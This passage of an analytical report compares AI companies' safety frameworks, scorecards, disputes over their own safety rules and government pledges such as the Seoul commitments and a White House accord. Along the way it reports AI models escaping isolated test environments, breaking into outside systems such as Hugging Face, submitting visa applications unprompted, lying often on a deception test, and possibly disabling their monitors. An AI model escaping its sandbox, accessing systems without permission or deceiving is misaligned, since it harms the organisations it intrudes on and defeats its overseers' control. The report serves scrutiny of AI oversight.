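The youth of the field is a better excuse for low scores in risk analysis than in governance. In risk analysis, the best practices of all 12 companies combined would score only 39 per cent, so the methods may not exist yet. In governance, the combined score is 75 per cent, but the median company gets 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have long used internal auditors and risk officers, and hiring them requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for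 having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

A company that is still learning which tests work has good reason to keep its framework's wording flexible, but regulators and customers need firmer wording to tell whether the company broke its word. Stelling and colleagues judged that the existing frameworks served companies' own learning better than outside scrutiny. Some lawmakers have nonetheless begun to rely on them for scrutiny, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

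### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than companies' pledges. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from company documents, safety test results, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Grades convert to points as in American universities, with an A worth 4, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

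| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
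| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Existential safety means being prepared to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found no credible plan for this at any company. The top-scoring companies earned their D grades mainly through research and support for outside researchers.

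The current harms area comes closest to measuring what companies do. It combines standard safety test results with a record of serious incidents. xAI failed partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did fairly well on tests, but reviewers also considered lawsuits over users' suicides. The claims in those lawsuits were still unproven, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will probably face more lawsuits than a small one, however careful it is.

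Reviewers also considered companies' conduct when grading governance. They marked Meta down, for instance, for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it, even though its written rules for protecting whistleblowers were reasonable.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This finding is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. A promise that lapses when a rival speeds up also does less to slow that rival than the unconditional promises in the race models.

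### How far to trust the grades

The reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked. This lets an expert count a serious problem more heavily than a missing document, but nobody else can recalculate the grade from the evidence. Some reviewers did not grade every area. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. A B and a D produce the same average as two Cs, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

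Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the index's reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's page for the index. People who know the evidence well may have good reasons for such views, but a more optimistic panel of experts might have given Anthropic a B for the same evidence. Because a severe panel lowers every company's grade, the ranking of the companies is more trustworthy than the grades themselves.

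Two of the indicators measure cooperation or agreement with campaigners more than safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both are among the ten information-sharing indicators. With equal weights, they would make up only about 3 per cent of the overall grade, too little to explain why any company failed.

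Mistral objected that the method unfairly penalises companies that release their weights, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, which measures whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by further training, something an open-weight developer can hardly do. But Z.ai also releases the weights of its strongest models and finished two places above xAI. Releasing weights also does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, did poorly on the safety tests and did not answer the survey.

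Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about seven months. Over the same period, the company stopped answering the survey, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Some of the fall probably reflects xAI's conduct, but the published grades don't show how much.

### Silence and good paperwork

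The three studies put the companies they have in common in a similar order, at very different levels.

| Company | White House commitments kept, by its own account | Safety framework | Overall safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

The scores differ because the studies use different standards. A company could satisfy many of the White House questions by publishing one relevant document, whereas the framework criteria require practices that no AI company has fully adopted. OpenAI's scores of 83 per cent and 33 per cent are both accurate, but neither means much unless the reader knows which test produced it.

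The three studies rank companies in a similar order, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the studies were independent. All three rely heavily on what companies publish, which favors companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading.

A study that scores companies on their public documents can rank a more careful company below a less careful one, even if everything in those documents is true. In a hypothetical example, a company that follows 90 per cent of good safety practices but publicly describes only half of those would score 45 per cent, while a company that follows 60 per cent and describes them all would score 60 per cent.

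A company's score for protecting its model weights can depend on how much it publishes about its security. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon one point out of three for protecting its weights. Stelling and colleagues gave it 74 per cent for security measures, the highest score of the 12 companies, because its framework described them over nearly three pages and named the encryption Amazon used. Amazon may have improved its security between the two studies, but it had certainly written more about it. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade companies' spending on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it, and acknowledged that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

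The zeros for internal audit are better evidence that a practice is missing than the zeros for security. A company that has hired independent auditors has good reason to mention it, so silence about auditors is fairly good evidence that there are none. Silence about a data centre's defences is much weaker evidence, since a careful company might keep quiet on purpose. However, a large company may describe its auditors somewhere other than its AI framework.

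Conversely, a company can score well for its promises without matching them in practice. xAI got 75 per cent for its commitments to tell the public about risks, although it had promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model's tests. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind on frameworks because Meta's wording was more specific, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counted research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

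Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how outside testing of a model related to its internal use. It disclosed that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended that it test earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they did not give the institute this information.

News coverage tends to blur these distinctions. When SaferAI published an earlier round of framework scores, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) treated the marks for companies' documents as if they measured practice. This is partly due to SaferAI's scale, which describes the higher marks in terms of how complete the "implementation" appears. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, and said that the grades do not certify how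 safely a model performs in use.

Scoring may still improve behaviour. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. That is plausible, since firms care about their reputation with recruits and regulators, but he has an interest in saying so. The easiest way to raise a score, however, is to write a better document. G42 got 90 per cent for promising yearly external audits, in a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, and it could earn that mark before any audit took place.

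## Cases where companies tested or changed their own safety rules

Several disputes since 2023 give some idea of what companies do when a safety rule would delay a launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks these disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts recent ones by whether the company evaded a rule by reading it narrowly, ignored it or changed it. Each kind needs a different remedy. A neutral referee could settle an argument over wording before a launch, and an outside inspector could catch a company ignoring its rule, but neither would stop a company that openly rewrites the rule first.

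### Reading a rule narrowly

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated High for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models with that rating, including protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses them on a large scale internally. Without this protection, a model that hacks well might disable the systems that monitor it.

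OpenAI did not have that protection ready. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, concedes that the company reviewed internal use only after it had happened, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report. OpenAI argued that it did not need a report because it intended the requirement to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and promised to make later versions clearer.

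The framework includes the phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", in its column on dangers, but its column on safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because a safeguard presumably exists to meet the danger described beside it, and that danger requires autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from the time the framework came out, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High hacking rating but added "probably", which suggests that at least one reader had doubts well before the dispute. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the framework. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion.

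OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the rule's wording. It was not sure that the model reached the High level in hacking, but assumed as a precaution that it did. It was also unsure about autonomy, because it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, yet it concluded that the model fell short. Taking the same precaution with autonomy would have triggered the safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of the rule.

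The evidence on autonomy was mixed. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI's tests and its internal experts agreed that the model lacked autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of autonomous work. According to OpenAI's own document, US government testers also saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. Experts were directing that work, so it was not an unaided attack, but it suggests that it was too early to rule out autonomy with confidence.

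The dispute resumed in July 2026, after other OpenAI models had escaped their test environments. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. The escapes make the clause look more important than it did in February, though they do not show which reading of it was correct.

Google's dispute was about what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

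When the Midas Project asked Google about new risk evaluations for Deep Think, a spokesperson said that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had run extra evaluations and that these had shown Deep Think to be safe enough for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate safety document. Gallagher takes this to mean that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days the public used a model whose evaluations nobody outside Google had seen.

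That is an inference, and the two scores are not quite comparable because Deep Think uses more computing on each answer. Solving puzzles is also not a dangerous skill. But the clause depends on how much performance improves, and a rise of more than 50 points is hard to call immaterial, so Google's first answer would be a weak excuse even if it were accurate. The second answer is better, because the quoted clause covers carrying out evaluations and does not mention publishing them. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept the promise as worded, but outsiders have only Google's word that it ran them.

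### Ignoring a rule

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much clearer rule. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a full safety framework. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when someone gives it a reason to lie. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent.

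xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. That is somewhat reasonable, because a programmer cares more about whether the code works than about what the model says in conversation. Gallagher answered that deception is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts than in one that only talks. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models when it was finishing the document a week earlier, but Gallagher mentions none.

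A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move such a score by about 1.6 points, so this result does not reliably show that the model lies less than half the time. The 71.9 per cent score is too far above half for chance to explain. Companies set few numerical thresholds, perhaps partly because such thresholds make breaches obvious.

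In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. It promised to devote 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Soon afterwards Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it never came close to receiving 20 per cent. Sam Altman replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

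Even then, nobody outside OpenAI could prove a breach. The company had given itself until 2027 and set no yearly schedule, so it could in principle have supplied almost nothing at first and made up for it later, although that was hard to believe after it disbanded the team.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because the 20 per cent applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the company owed 20 over four years, or five a year. If it used 250 units in a later year, five would be 2 per cent of that year's total.

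### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the main example of a company rewriting its own safety rules. Gallagher calls it the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. The first version, from September 2023, matched capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Its central promise, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

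Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that reached the threshold for being able to copy itself and survive on its own had automatically required stricter safeguards. The October 2024 version required more testing instead. It also lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

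Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. The first of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

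Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be unable to meet the stricter safety levels on its own. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". It could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the worked race, by contrast, one firm's binding restraint cut the risk of disaster from 20 to 13 per cent. The results differ mainly because the firms in that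 race are assumed to be equally dangerous at any given speed, while Anthropic believes that some of its rivals are more dangerous than it is. If it is right, slowing down alone could make things worse. However, every company in a race has an interest in believing that its rivals are more dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a commercially ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. His worry is still plausible, and OpenAI's decision about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex looks like the kind of judgement such pressure might affect. Dropping the penalty is one way to relieve the pressure, but another is to let someone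 else decide whether a model has crossed the line.

In the simplest sense, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause. It had always described the policy as a document that would change, and it acknowledged that it had never faced the choice between pausing and falling behind. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments anyway. Their case is strong in one respect, because a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that prospect came closer. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

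### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors. The last row of the table follows from the other rows and is not in the policy itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
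| Every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The definition of "highly capable" included a model's ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Economists worry most about a close race with a careless rival, which is probably also the most likely case. The promises in the first two rows depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about what competitors are building, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

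Anthropic replaced the old rule with duties to explain itself. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and another senior official approve each report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models also being dangerous, the board and the company's independent trust must approve it too. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law.

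Anthropic's safety policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the cuts are that extensive. In February, Anthropic said that no current model required such a review, but that it was already testing the process.

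Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology moves this fast, but it makes it difficult for outsiders to hold the company to any particular wording.

Dario Amodei defended the change in October 2026, in a public reply to Calvin, who had listed it among nine complaints about Anthropic. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that the company needed the flexibility and that its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He counted its support for California's law, its strict filters on biology and its delay of Claude Mythos among those decisions. Mowshowitz agreed that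 they had been very costly to Anthropic, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

### METR's review of the Risk Report

If Karnofsky is right, a company that no longer has to pause should be franker about its models' dangers. The 186-page August report gives him some support. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's disclosure that for eleven months it failed to notice a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses incidents that few companies would choose to advertise, including a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

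METR, the evaluation group, read the fuller internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so it offers less reassurance as models improve.

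They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This was partly because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The report was unusually candid, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but someone who read only the public version would have come away with too favourable a view.

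Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. A veto right does little damage to the credibility of a critical review that is published anyway, but a company could use it to keep other reviews from the public, which is the greater concern.

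METR got much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could say whether anything had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had complained in February about this vagueness over whether a threshold has been crossed, and the answer can depend heavily on who decides. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical of the equivalent part of the February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

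In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies followed. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might require an accountant in the same position to step aside, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

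Friendly reviewers would probably go easy on a company, so the ties cast more doubt on METR's agreement that the risk was low than on its criticisms. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a report is inadequate but cannot delay a model.

### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic kept one of the main promises in its old policy, which called for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model reached the level at which it might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could not be sure whether its newest models had reached that level, so it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. They include classifiers that check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists, so the company exempts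 some trusted users.

Accounts of the cost vary. In February 2026, while explaining why it could not promise more, Anthropic said it had managed these safeguards "at reasonable costs". In October, while answering critics, Amodei listed strong biological safeguards among the things that had been very costly commercially. Both may be true, since the filters turn away more business as the company grows. The eleven-month gap also shows that a company can keep such a promise in good faith without fully achieving the intended result.

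OpenAI's model Astra tested a stricter rule. Under the company's framework, if a model is rated Critical in hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready.

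This was a real sacrifice, because a delay that month could have lost OpenAI customers to Anthropic. But OpenAI followed its rule only in part. Its announcement listed new controls without setting out a Critical standard, and some development continued. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet rated the model Critical, though it had been more cautious in February, when it treated a model as High because it could not rule out that rating. Eleven days after the announcement, the company was rewriting the framework, now that its models were reaching the levels described in it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

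On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. It limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Paying customers notice such interruptions, so they are better evidence of a commercial cost than the August announcement.

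### Why these cases give no rate of failure

The number of these episodes is a poor guide to how often companies break their own rules. Most are known because a watchdog objected, and companies rarely make the news for following a rule. Some breaches also never come to light. The table shows two invented industries in which safety rules conflict with a company's plans 100 times.

| | Rules followed | Rules broken | Followed, and publicly known | Broken, and publicly known | Apparent failure rate | True failure rate |
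|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful companies, active watchdogs | 90 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 71% | 10% |
| Less careful companies, good publicity | 50 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 50% |

Of the two industries, the more careful one looks far worse in the public record. Nobody knows which one the AI industry resembles more. The count itself is also uncertain, because Astra could be put in either category and Google's case depends on evaluations that outsiders have not seen.

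These cases are better evidence of how safety rules fail than of how often they fail. No outsider with the power to decide ruled on any of them before the launch. xAI's rule failed despite its clear wording, and the vague wording of OpenAI's rule gave the company a defence that nobody could test in time. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of every occasion on which a rule applied, including decisions that companies made internally and never announced. Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, which could supply part of that list for Anthropic.

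## Pledges made to governments and the laws built on them

A company that breaks or rewrites its own safety rule mostly answers to itself. A promise to a government could change that, because governments can inspect companies, fine them and refuse to buy from them. So far governments have rarely used those powers to hold AI companies to their promises, and the laws that followed mainly require them to follow rules they wrote themselves.

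The table compares three sets of promises that companies have made since the White House commitments of 2023.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others |
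| What they promised | To publish a safety framework with thresholds and follow it | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | General principles, such as keeping people in control |
| By when | February 2025 | No date at first; later, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No date |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | Nobody in particular |
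| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The Seoul commitments

According to Gallagher, the major American AI companies promised world leaders at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would follow their safety frameworks and set risk tiers that trigger particular safeguards. Developers from Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed too. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Any signatory without a framework had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish one.

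Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the deadline. xAI produced a draft in February that was mostly placeholders, and published its full framework six months late. In December 2025, METR found only 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none ten months after the deadline. Mistral still had none in June 2026.

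The deadline probably did some good, since three large companies finished their frameworks at almost the same time, which is hard to explain otherwise. But it applied only to publishing a document, and the median framework scored 18 per cent when SaferAI graded them. The promise to stay below the thresholds was weaker still, because each company set its own thresholds and could move them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Seoul commitments gave governments no way to prevent this.

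### The test incidents of summer 2026

The next major promise followed a series of accidents. Developers test a model's hacking skill in an evaluation environment, a set of computers that should be isolated from all others. If the isolation fails, a model attempting a hacking exercise can end up attacking a real organisation.

Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models got out of their environments, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

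The White House first responded in early August by meeting the leading developers and agreeing on a voluntary framework with them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish its rules and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A secret promise is of little use to outsiders, who cannot tell whether a company has broken it.

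On 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI already employed people who saw the danger, but it had no way for their warnings to stop the work.

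### Four layers of control

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long plus signatures. The name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Reports disagree on whether the sixth company is xAI or SpaceX, but both names refer to the same signatory. Elon Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

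Each company promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes from the document:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering outside systems "in unintended ways".
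- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

If a model under test finds an open path to the internet, a monitor should raise an alarm. If the alarm is broken, the internal team should discover that in a routine check, and the auditor may catch the fault if the team misses it. If managers know about the fault but prefer to keep testing, the committee should hear about it from someone else. That last step directly addresses the failure that *The New York Times* described at OpenAI.

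More layers of checking make it more likely that someone notices a broken control, but they do little about a control that was too weak from the start. If three independent checks each missed a broken control 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. However, the internal team and the auditor both examine whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a monitor designed to catch half of all escapes passes if it catches half.

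Companies promised thresholds in the Seoul commitments, but nobody would check them. Under the Accord, made in Washington, they promised checks but set no level of danger at which a company has to stop and no limit on how fast it may develop new models. All six signatories of the Accord also signed in Seoul, so they could ask their new auditors to check their old thresholds, though nothing in the four layers obliges them to.

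### A morally binding promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The Accord is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), and the White House announced no penalty for breaking it. But the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

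The people in the room seem to have understood the agreement differently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished.

A company could face consequences for breaking a pledge even if the pledge carries no formal penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Five days later, he chose its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead a new AI task force alongside the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

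The administration can also punish a company informally. Anthropic, for example, lost its federal business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Companies have good reason to fear such pressure, but it depends at least as much on a company's standing with the president as on its safety record, so it gives them only a rough incentive to be careful.

### What the task force has done

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, had a case to deal with before its first official meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

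They did not explain what they would do about it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This may prove more useful than the threat, because a government that hears about one company's escape within days can tell the others what to look for.

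The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on risks to computer security and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and keeping control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

### The December deadlines

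The Accord's commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House statement that followed the meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments by date.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | Still without a date |
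|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | Have minimum internal standards in place | Completing the controls |
| Internal team | Form it | | Its first full check |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | | Finishing an audit |
| Board committee | | Aim to meet and review compliance | Fixing what it finds |

The dates are useful because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. The deadlines are also short, at about three months after the signing for the auditor and four for the standards, whereas the Seoul signatories had about nine months to write a document.

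However, all the dated steps come before any evidence that the controls work. An auditor hired on 31 December is unlikely to finish a serious assessment in a month, so a committee that meets in January will probably have only the company's own account to review. The committee could also meet before the standards exist, since the two share a deadline. The companies also agreed in September to meet regularly and work out shared standards for AI safety, but the December timetable has no date for those. The minimum standards due in January are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

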